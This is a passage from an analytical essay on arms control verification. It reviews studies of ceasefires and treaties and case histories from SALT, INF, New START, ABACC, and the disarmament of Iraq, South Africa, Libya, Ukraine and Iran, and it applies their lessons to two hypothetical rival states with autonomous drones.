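Page Fortna's 2003 article *Scraps of Paper?* reduced the problem by comparing states that had recently fought each other. She studied how long peace lasted after about four dozen ceasefires in wars between states since 1945. She controlled for how decisively the war had ended, how deadly it had been, how strong the two sides were, and other factors that might affect the chances of peace. Peace still lasted longer under stronger agreements. The measures associated with a longer peace included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by third parties, peacekeeping and joint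 commissions to settle disputes.

These measures would matter to B because a demilitarised zone gives it warning time and a joint commission can establish whether a drone that crossed the border had lost its way. But a few dozen ceasefires are a small sample for separating the effects of several measures that often come together. Statistical controls can also adjust only for differences that researchers can measure. If leaders who were privately tired of war agreed to stronger terms, their tiredness may explain some of the peace.

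In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter reported that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Negotiations to end a civil war always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. Walter explained this as a commitment problem, in which rebels who hand in their weapons and merge with the government's army cannot defend themselves if the government breaks its word.

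Walter addressed rival explanations by showing that the pattern held whatever the two sides' goals, ideology or ethnicity. But outsiders choose where to offer guarantees, and may avoid wars they expect to continue. There were also few guaranteed settlements, so "always" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Unlike rebels, states such as A and B can keep separate armies after making peace, so they may need a guarantor less, though a state that gives up the only weapon it could defend itself with is in a similar position to the rebels.

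Promises that no outsider enforces may still have some value. In *Contracting for Peace* (2010), Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme found that states with non-aggression pacts were less likely to fight each other, although such pacts have a poor reputation because Germany broke its 1939 pact with the Soviet Union in less than two years. A public promise may deter aggression because breaking it would damage a state's reputation. But selection is a serious alternative explanation. These pacts require no disarmament or inspections, so governments that expect peace give up little by signing them, and a government planning an attack can sign one as a disguise.

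Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed selection more directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, their 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, then compared members with similarly inclined non-members. Ratifying the treaty was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

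This is better evidence than a plain comparison of members and non-members, but it depends on the assumption that a state's general attitude to treaties captures its reasons for joining this one. A government might sign many environmental and human rights agreements and still want a bomb. Few states have tried to build one, so a small number of cases can influence the result. The treaty also comes with inspections, security guarantees from allies and help with civilian nuclear power, so it is hard to tell how much the promise itself contributed.

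### Where the findings agree and clash

Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of relations between states. Both kinds of research favoured the same policy: generally reciprocate, and offer an occasional unilateral concession when both sides are stuck in hostility. Their agreement is useful evidence because the two methods have different weaknesses. Students in a laboratory risk almost nothing, unlike governments, but experimenters set the students' conditions, whereas governments choose when to make concessions and to whom.

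In both Walter's civil wars and the bargaining experiments, conflict is more common where a party can expect to be at the other's mercy later. But many laboratory subjects kept promises that nothing compelled them to keep, while negotiators in civil wars usually failed unless an enforcer guaranteed the agreement. The higher stakes in civil wars are a likely reason for this difference, so A and B should be cautious about relying on the laboratory result.

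The findings differ most for people who are disposed to distrust. Lindskold's competitive subjects responded to GRIT, but the most sceptical Americans barely responded to costly signals about Iran. Lindskold's subjects changed their behaviour after many rounds with a partner whose cooperation earned them points, though they may never have changed their opinion of it. The Americans were asked for their opinion of a state that their country had opposed for decades, and had nothing to gain by changing their minds. If this explains the different results, A might obtain restraint from a sceptical B well before it obtains trust, provided that B benefits from restraint and can reverse it.

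No result so far isolates the effect of verification. The peacekeepers and joint commissions Fortna studied collect information, but they also separate armies and settle quarrels, so we can't infer from their success what a drone inspector would achieve alone. Demilitarised zones may be the easiest of these measures for A and B to adopt, because an observer can tell that a drone is in the wrong place without knowing what software it runs. The protection would depend on the drone's range. A zone ten kilometres wide gives useful warning of an infantry attack, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses it in six minutes.

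## Case histories of arms treaties between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles fifteen years before they agreed to let each other's inspectors watch missiles being destroyed. At first they relied on satellites and chose limits that satellites could check.

### Satellites and missile silos

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year Interim Agreement. It banned them from starting to build fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. It also limited the United States to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62, according to the text in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*.

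A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Silos suited this approach because they are deep concrete shafts that take months to build and cannot move, so satellites have many chances to photograph them. Article V of the agreement required each side to check compliance with its own national technical means. It also barred each side from interfering with the other's means of verification or deliberately hiding things.

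Satellite images showed launchers but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, addressed this with a counting rule. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile.

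SALT II also had to distinguish bombers from aircraft that looked like them. A reconnaissance version of a bomber was exempt from the limits only if it had what the text in the National Academies volume calls "functionally related observable differences", which were visible features, such as a missing bomb bay, showing that it could not operate as a bomber. A's piloted drones have no such feature if only their software separates them from autonomous ones. A and B would have to create one, perhaps by building piloted drones with a processor too weak to choose targets and letting inspectors open the casing.

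Disputes about compliance went to a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private. It had completed fifteen sessions by September 1979, when its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, testified at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Buchheim thought this had made the exchanges more candid, though he admitted it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

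One dispute began in 1973, when the United States suspected that the Soviet Union was digging new silos. Satellites had found the holes, but the Americans had to ask what they were for. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article of the time, reports that the Soviets said they were bunkers for missile technicians, which SALT I allowed. The State Department later found no clear-cut Soviet violation of the agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* objected that such legalistic defences can be self-defeating if they ignore the political context.

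The argument over the Soviet SS-19 missile was harder to settle. The Interim Agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviets would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The American delegation therefore announced that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one. The SS-19 was much bigger than the missile it replaced, but the Soviets had never accepted the American definition, so deploying the missile broke no agreed rule.

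*Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper critical of the treaties, says that the SS-19 reportedly first flew in early 1973, and that American intelligence took until early 1975 to estimate its size confidently enough to question the Soviets. A two-year delay may be acceptable for a missile that takes longer than that to deploy in large numbers, but a former adversary could reprogram every drone it owned in a small fraction of that time.

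### The Biological Weapons Convention

The superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention about six weeks before SALT I. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but it has no inspectors and did not require states to declare their laboratories. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites could do little to detect violations, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the building looks the same either way.

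The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made civilian drugs and vaccines and provided cover for weapons research. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments suspected that the Soviets were cheating but badly underestimated the scale.

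A large clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1994, 15 years after the leak, Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

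Visits alone did not settle whether the Soviet biological program was peaceful. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that was hard to reconcile with civilian research, but their hosts denied any weapons work. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to reciprocal visits, but these stopped before any took place at Russian military laboratories.

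A Soviet tour of American sites in December 1991 may have achieved more than visits to Soviet sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote in *Biohazard* that until he took part in the tour, he had believed the United States had a secret biological weapons programme of its own. This is one man's recollection, published after he moved to the United States. If it is accurate, Soviet officials had been developing weapons partly out of fear of a programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969, and inspections might have corrected the mistake years earlier.

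In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether anyone could verify the ban. Over the next two years the group assessed 21 possible measures. Some, such as satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, needed no access to a site. Others required inspectors to interview staff, audit records, take samples or stay at a site permanently.

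VEREX concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, but that some combinations could increase confidence that states were complying. For example, a declared vaccine plant that buys far more growth medium than its output requires may simply be wasteful. If samples from its drains also contain a strain of anthrax that its vaccines don't use, that explanation becomes much less likely. The experts assessed the measures mainly on paper and did not test them against a government that was hiding a programme.

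Negotiators spent the rest of the decade drafting an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would risk exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories, a severe case of the transparency-security trade-off.

### The first inspections on Soviet territory

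At a conference in Stockholm in 1986, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors after resisting them for decades. The 35 states at the conference, including the United States, Canada and almost all of Europe, were negotiating over military exercises because these can conceal preparations for an attack. For the first eighteen months, the Soviet Union mainly wanted declarations of peaceful intent, while the NATO countries wanted measures they could check.

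Under the final agreement, states had to announce large exercises 42 days in advance and invite observers to any that involved more than 17,000 troops or 300 tanks. A military man quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1986) explained that tanks are easier than men to count on satellite photographs. If satellite photographs showed two unannounced divisions manoeuvring near the Dnieper, for example, another state could demand an inspection, and the Soviet Union could not refuse.

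The same newspaper's report, *Europe Security Pact Approved*, called this the first time Moscow had accepted automatic on-site inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. But under the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), no state had to admit more than three inspections a year. Lars-Erik Lundin therefore thinks the inspections mattered less as protection against surprise attack than as a breakthrough in principle. He adds that the military establishments of several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had strongly resisted on-site inspection.

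Joseph Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, reviewed 18 inspections carried out under the agreement. The official reports suggested that states had wanted to follow the rules in every case, but he also heard occasional rumours that some inspections had not respected the spirit of the agreement. Inspectors who want to be invited back may have reason to avoid criticism in their reports.

### Missiles destroyed under observation

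The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base the treaty covered. Inspectors visited the bases to check the lists, then watched crews burn, blow up, crush or cut apart the missiles. Later they returned to confirm that the bases had closed. For thirteen years they could also make short-notice visits, at first up to twenty a year. A total ban made their work easier because any INF missile they found after 1991 would have been a violation. Under a numerical limit, they would have had to work out whether each missile they saw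 exceeded the limit.

The hardest problem was that the treaty let the Soviet Union go on building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore stationed up to 30 monitors outside the SS-25 assembly plant at Votkinsk. Day and night, they checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and they could X-ray missile canisters. Soviet monitors did the same job at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

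This method worked at Votkinsk because the missiles were huge and their final assembly took place behind one gate. A and B's permitted and forbidden drones also look alike, but the method would be harder to apply to them because many small workshops could assemble drones, and A could install the forbidden software after a drone had passed the monitors.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty missed some missiles because they could visit only the sites the treaty listed. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union was destroying under the treaty. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Moscow said it had handed them over before signing and so had no duty to declare them. The number of missiles was small, but a former adversary could likewise store drones with an ally and leave them out of its declaration.

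### The dispute that ended the INF Treaty

On-site inspections under the treaty ended on schedule in 2001, as did the monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

In 2018, American intelligence officials explained how they thought Russia had got around the INF Treaty. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile from a fixed launcher at forbidden ranges if it intended to use the missile only at sea or from aircraft. The officials said Russia had fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

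Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers what it said was the missile's launch canister, but American officials did not attend because a stationary exhibit could not show how far the missile flies. Range depends on the fuel and the engine, so even a hands-on inspection might not have settled the question without flight data. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August. Its NATO allies had endorsed the accusation, but most of the evidence remained secret, so outsiders could not check it.

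Russia made its own accusations, saying that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles and that armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, return from their missions. The negotiators of 1987 had not settled how their definition applied to armed drones, and A and B should expect similar trouble with machines that have not been invented yet.

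### The Argentine-Brazilian inspectorate

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil both had military governments, ambitious nuclear programmes and plants closed to international inspectors. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each suspected the other might build a bomb.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved before they had any inspections. In 1979 they settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná River, and in 1980 they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to a uranium enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret, and Sarney returned the invitation the next year. Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, went to an air force base in 1990 and symbolically closed a deep shaft apparently meant for a nuclear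 test.

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint nuclear inspectorate, ABACC. Each country declares its nuclear material to ABACC, which checks the declarations by measuring the material, examining plant records and using seals and cameras. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants, so each side's experts learn at first hand what the other has. Under a second agreement that year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects the plants, which helps to reassure countries that might suspect the two neighbours of covering for each other.

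Even countries on good terms with their neighbours have kept secrets from inspectors. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying it had to protect their design, and this led to a dispute with the IAEA in 2004. Under the compromise, inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges and account for the uranium going in and out, so they could detect missing uranium without seeing the machines. Inspectors checking for unauthorised copies of a drone's software have no equivalent of missing uranium to look for, because copying the software leaves the original in place.

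Argentina and Brazil were also an easier case than A and B. They had last fought each other in the early 1850s, and neither seems to have come close to building a bomb. ABACC kept suspicion low through later economic crises and changes of government, but it did not have to overcome the memory of a recent war.

### New START from inspections to expiry

Inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, could count warheads, which satellites could not do. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. When inspectors reached a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts showed them its front end, with the warheads under covers that hid their design. If the hosts said that an object under a cover was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could test it with a radiation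 detector. Because the hosts had to give the numbers before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, they risked being caught if any number was false.

The two sides also exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved between bases. By February 2023 the State Department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States stopped sharing most of its data in response. Both governments said they would respect the numerical limits. The State Department later reported that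 it could no longer determine whether Russia was within the warhead limit, though it did not think Russia had gone far beyond it. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but its information about warheads had come from inspectors, whose access depended on Russian consent.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main numerical limits for another year. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), the arms control specialists Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein pointed out that this would leave out the treaty's definitions and verification. As an example of what could now change unseen, Lewis mentioned American submarines. The Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each to comply with the treaty, and he believed it could reverse this fairly easily.

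Lewis and Stein also discussed a press report that American and Russian negotiators had made a handshake deal to respect the limits for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that the two countries had no treaties limiting their arsenals, no tacit understandings and no talks on new agreements, and that Washington had shown no interest in Putin's offer. If the deal existed, its six months ran out in August. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force, but they don't limit any weapons.

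President Trump wants any new treaty to include China, which says its arsenal is too small for it to join. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump said he had presented a "denuclearization" proposal to President Xi in May, but the Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start,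 or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed that no negotiations were under way. It urged the nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles. Without inspectors, each side could verify a freeze on the size of the other's forces much better than a ban on adding warheads.

### Whether trust or verification came first

Political change came first in the cases where a state had to open its territory to inspectors. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, dates the Soviet concessions on inspection to after Gorbachev took office in 1985 and attributes them to wider domestic and international politics. The inspection technology had hardly changed. Argentina and Brazil settled their river dispute and returned to civilian rule before they created ABACC. SALT I needed less political change because satellites could verify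 it without either side admitting inspectors.

Verification may still have strengthened trust once it began. The Stockholm inspections set a precedent for the INF Treaty a year later, and the INF inspections gave both militaries practice for the larger START I treaty of 1991. But Gorbachev's wider reforms, which continued throughout these years, could explain the whole sequence. New START is a reason not to expect too much of verification, since 328 inspections did not stop relations from collapsing over Ukraine.

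In *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that domestic political volatility can make rivals more willing to cooperate, because upheaval in one state makes the other less sure what that state will want in future. A government that was certain its rival was hostile then has some reason to find out whether that is still true, and an agreement lets it do so while limiting the risk.

In the example from the discussion of reassurance, B's payoff is 0 if both sides show restraint, −10 if A exploits its restraint and −4 if B arms. Suppose that inspections would tell B in time whether A was showing restraint, but would lower B's payoff by 1 by exposing secrets. If B's trust in A is 0.05, B will arm without the information, which would improve its expected payoff by only 0.2 before subtracting that 1. If its trust is 0.95, B will show restraint without the information, which would add only 0.3.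 At a trust of 0.5, the information would add 2. The gain exceeds the loss from exposed secrets when trust is between 0.25 and about 0.83, and upheaval in A could move B's trust into that range from above or below.

The Soviet Union under Gorbachev and the new civilian governments of South America fit this pattern. But volatility can also destroy agreements, since a new government may repudiate what the last one signed. Signs of upheaval are also easy to find after the fact in almost any country that signed a treaty, so a fair test has to include periods of upheaval that produced no treaty.

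David Trachtenberg, a former US deputy under secretary of defense, thinks politics now rules out any useful treaty. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to overturn it, so they share no idea of stability to write into a treaty. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control "works best when needed least". He says that the Soviet Union used arms control to seek unilateral advantage, and that its largest build-up of missiles able to strike American forces came after it signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He also cites Russian violations of the INF Treaty and of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory. He favours keeping lines of communication open but warns against turning discussions into negotiations.

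Trachtenberg is right that inspectors cannot reconcile opposed aims, and events in 2026 have so far supported his pessimism about negotiations. But rivals with opposed aims can still strike a bargain. In Fearon's model, A and B want the same territory, yet both gain by avoiding the losses of a war. The Soviet Union was not satisfied with the world order in 1972, yet it accepted a limit on launchers that American satellites could check. Gray's remark also leaves out the middle of the range in the example, where rivals distrust each other enough to need inspections but not so much that they would ignore the results.

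## Case histories of states and armed groups that disarmed

The superpowers both gave up missiles and inspected each other's disarmament, but after the Gulf War of 1991 only the losing side had to disarm. An American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, and the United Nations Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time, and Iraq could not freely sell oil until they were satisfied.

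### Iraq's missing evidence

A new UN commission, UNSCOM, took charge of everything except the nuclear programme, which went to a special IAEA team. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who inspected Iraq, South Africa and Libya, describes that team's work first-hand in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks the inspectors found hidden facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings, sat through a stand-off of several days in a car park, and obtained progress reports on the bomb programme.

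By the end of 1992 most of Iraq's nuclear facilities were in ruins. UNSCOM went on to supervise the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, many of them empty, and demolished al-Hakam, a plant that had produced anthrax. But the nuclear team feared that its mandate might soon end, and it destroyed some equipment before anyone had studied it, losing the chance to learn how far Iraq had advanced its designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. When inspectors later asked about such equipment, Iraqi officials often replied that the inspectors should already know about it because they had destroyed it.

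Iraq did more damage to its own case. It was telling the truth when it said it had destroyed its stocks, but it could no longer prove it. In the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its missiles, chemical shells and biological agents without inspectors, apparently to hide how much it had owned, and it had few records that could prove the quantities. When inspectors returned in 2002, Iraqi officials dug up bomb fragments and suggested testing the soil where they said they had dumped anthrax. The tests could show that someone had poured out anthrax there, but not how much.

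Iraq also kept inspectors out of places that held no weapons. Coe and Vaynman, in whose model states refuse inspections that reveal too much, found that most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to question the office's staff because it was responsible for concealing weapons programmes. But the office also guarded Saddam, and the CIA, which was supporting plots against him, had placed agents in inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

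Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. As a prisoner in 2004, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. Kelley rejects the idea of deliberate ambiguity, because in 2002 and 2003 Iraqi officials insisted that they had no nuclear programme and offered full help in proving it. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Iraq could deny having weapons and still want to hide the state of its army and the layout of its palaces. The recordings are better evidence than the interview, because Saddam did not make them for his captors.

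The nuclear team found no revived programme before the invasion of March 2003, and a large American investigation later confirmed this. The monitoring was sound, but the American government still reached the wrong judgement. Kelley says that much of what governments told the inspectors in 2002 repeated suspicions the inspectors had settled a decade earlier, and that American officials pressed them to declare some issues "unsettled". He has an interest in defending the inspectors, but the investigation supports him on the main point.

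### South Africa's uranium accounts

By 1989 South Africa had built six simple nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling in February 1990, and in 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to declare all its nuclear material. It declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, but did not say what the uranium had been for, which the agreement did not require it to disclose.

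The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that the IAEA's report of September 1992 mentioned no signs of a weapons programme but noted "apparent discrepancies" in the accounts of two enrichment plants. Two inspectors were already in South Africa asking about these discrepancies on 24 March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The disclosure was voluntary, but it came after three years of silence, and his officials had finished destroying the programme's documents the day before.

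*Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud* ("Nuclear verification in South Africa"), by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, explains how the agency checked the accounts. Natural uranium contains about 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. An enrichment plant divides this isotope between an enriched product and depleted waste without creating or destroying any, so the amounts in the two should add up to the amount that went in.

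A small error in measuring a uranium plant's waste can make it look as if the owner has hidden enough material for a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has processed 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235. Its owner declares 400 kilograms of product enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 360 kilograms of uranium-235. If the remaining 99,600 kilograms of waste contain 0.30 per cent, the waste accounts for another 299. About 52 kilograms are then missing, roughly enough for a simple bomb. But if the waste really contains 0.35 per cent, it accounts for 349 kilograms, and only about 2 are missing.

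At South Africa's larger enrichment plant, which made reactor fuel, the accountants had entered assumed values for the waste instead of measured ones. The plant's operating records showed that much more uranium-235 had gone into the waste store than the accounts listed, and samples from the store confirmed it. At the smaller plant, which made the bomb material, nobody had kept exact accounts of the waste. Inspectors used several thousand records of the plant's daily operating condition to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. The result agreed with South Africa's declaration.

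South Africa's destruction of documents made the bombs themselves harder to trace. But records of the melting of the uranium parts had survived, and they matched the accounts of the agency that took the metal back. Inspectors also compared the serial numbers on leftover components with the manufacturing records. Von Baeckmann and colleagues concluded that they had no reason to think the declaration was incomplete, but admitted that some uncertainty always remains with a large programme. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

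### What cooperation adds to an inspection

Investigating South Africa's bombs took about 30 person-days in the field, and reconciling its uranium accounts took hundreds more. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspections in Iraq took about 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995. South Africa's programme was smaller, but the country also told inspectors where to look and let them choose what to check.

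South Africa and Iraq had both destroyed evidence. Inspectors could still check South Africa's account because different organisations had recorded the same events for different purposes. To hide enough uranium for a bomb, South Africa would have had to falsify thousands of daily logs, the accounts of two agencies and the contents of the waste store, and make them all agree. Each record the inspectors asked for could have exposed a lie. For what Iraq had destroyed in 1991, inspectors had little besides Iraq's own statements, and Iraq had already lied about much else.

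Cooperation also helped inspectors deal with false alarms. In South Africa, they unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives and traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched metal. In Iraq, several samples contaminated at the IAEA gave false alarms, which led to wrongful accusations against the country.

South Africa refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs, but Kelley does not think this hindered the inspectors. Cooperation was not always persuasive. Iraq cooperated in 2002 after years of deception and under threat of invasion, when a government still hiding weapons would also have had reason to appear helpful. If A ever wants to prove that it has scrapped its autonomous drones, it should let B watch the scrapping, and start keeping factory and maintenance records long before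 anyone asks for them.

### Libya and Ukraine after they disarmed

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Britain and others had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts two months earlier, and the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had just watched the invasion of Iraq. Libya surrendered a set of bomb drawings from Pakistan that Western intelligence had not known about. Kelley and another inspector visited about 20 sites and found no sign that Libya had begun to build a weapon. The United States removed the centrifuge equipment. Kelley says that Libya stopped cooperating as soon as it had what it wanted, an end to sanctions and a return to the oil market.

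Libya's chemical disarmament turned out to be incomplete. In 2011 its new government declared several hundred shells of mustard agent that Gaddafi's officials had hidden.

When Gaddafi used force against an uprising in 2011, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and NATO's bombing helped the rebels defeat him. He was killed that year. North Korea's government said the West had persuaded Libya to disarm so that it could attack the country. By this account, a government that gives up its weapons programme loses its only protection against a stronger enemy.

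Others argue that Gaddafi had nothing that would have protected him. Most of his centrifuges had never run, and Kelley objects to treating Libya as proof that cooperation fails, because the country had only drawings and no way of using them. An uprising, not the surrender of the centrifuges, brought on the war. This argument is right about what Libya had in 2003, but it does not show what Libya might have built in the eight years before the war. The United States and Britain had not signed any treaty to defend Gaddafi or leave him in power, but a government deciding whether to disarm will still notice that the states that welcomed his decision later helped overthrow him.

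When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine sent the last of them to Russia in 1996. Kelley notes that no international body systematically verified this, although American inspectors could check the elimination of missiles and silos under START I. In return for the warheads, Ukraine received fuel for its power stations, financial help and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. In the memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

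Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to disarm when he was president.

Defenders of the 1994 decision reply that Ukraine had the warheads but could not use them, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. To take control, Ukraine would have needed a year or more, a great deal of money and replacements for ageing warheads, while its economy was collapsing and the West would have withheld its help. Russia would also have had a reason to attack before Ukraine finished, as in Powell's account of preventive war.

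The defenders have the stronger case that Ukraine could not have had a working deterrent in 1994, but firmer guarantees were another alternative to the memorandum. Ukraine had asked for them, and the United States insisted on the word "assurances" because it did not want an obligation to fight. The memorandum therefore depended on the restraint of Russia, the country most likely to attack, which also had a veto in the Security Council. Boris Yeltsin may have signed it sincerely, but by 2014 Russia had another president and a stronger army, and Ukraine could not take its warheads back.

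### Iran's inspections and their collapse

Under its 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran, which had no nuclear bomb, gave up most of its means of making one quickly. It shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and promised not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year.

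Inspectors watched Iran's whole chain of production, from uranium mines to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium and centrifuges from monitored sites or build an entire second chain. If inspectors wanted to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, it could delay them for up to 24 days. Critics said this was long enough to clear out a laboratory. Supporters answered that enrichment leaves traces of uranium that are very hard to remove. Computer work on a bomb's design, however, leaves no such traces.

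The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main limits. President Trump objected that many of the limits would expire and that they did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer, and it had cut back the inspectors' access. The agreement failed even though verification worked, because inspections could not assure Iran that the next American president would keep it.

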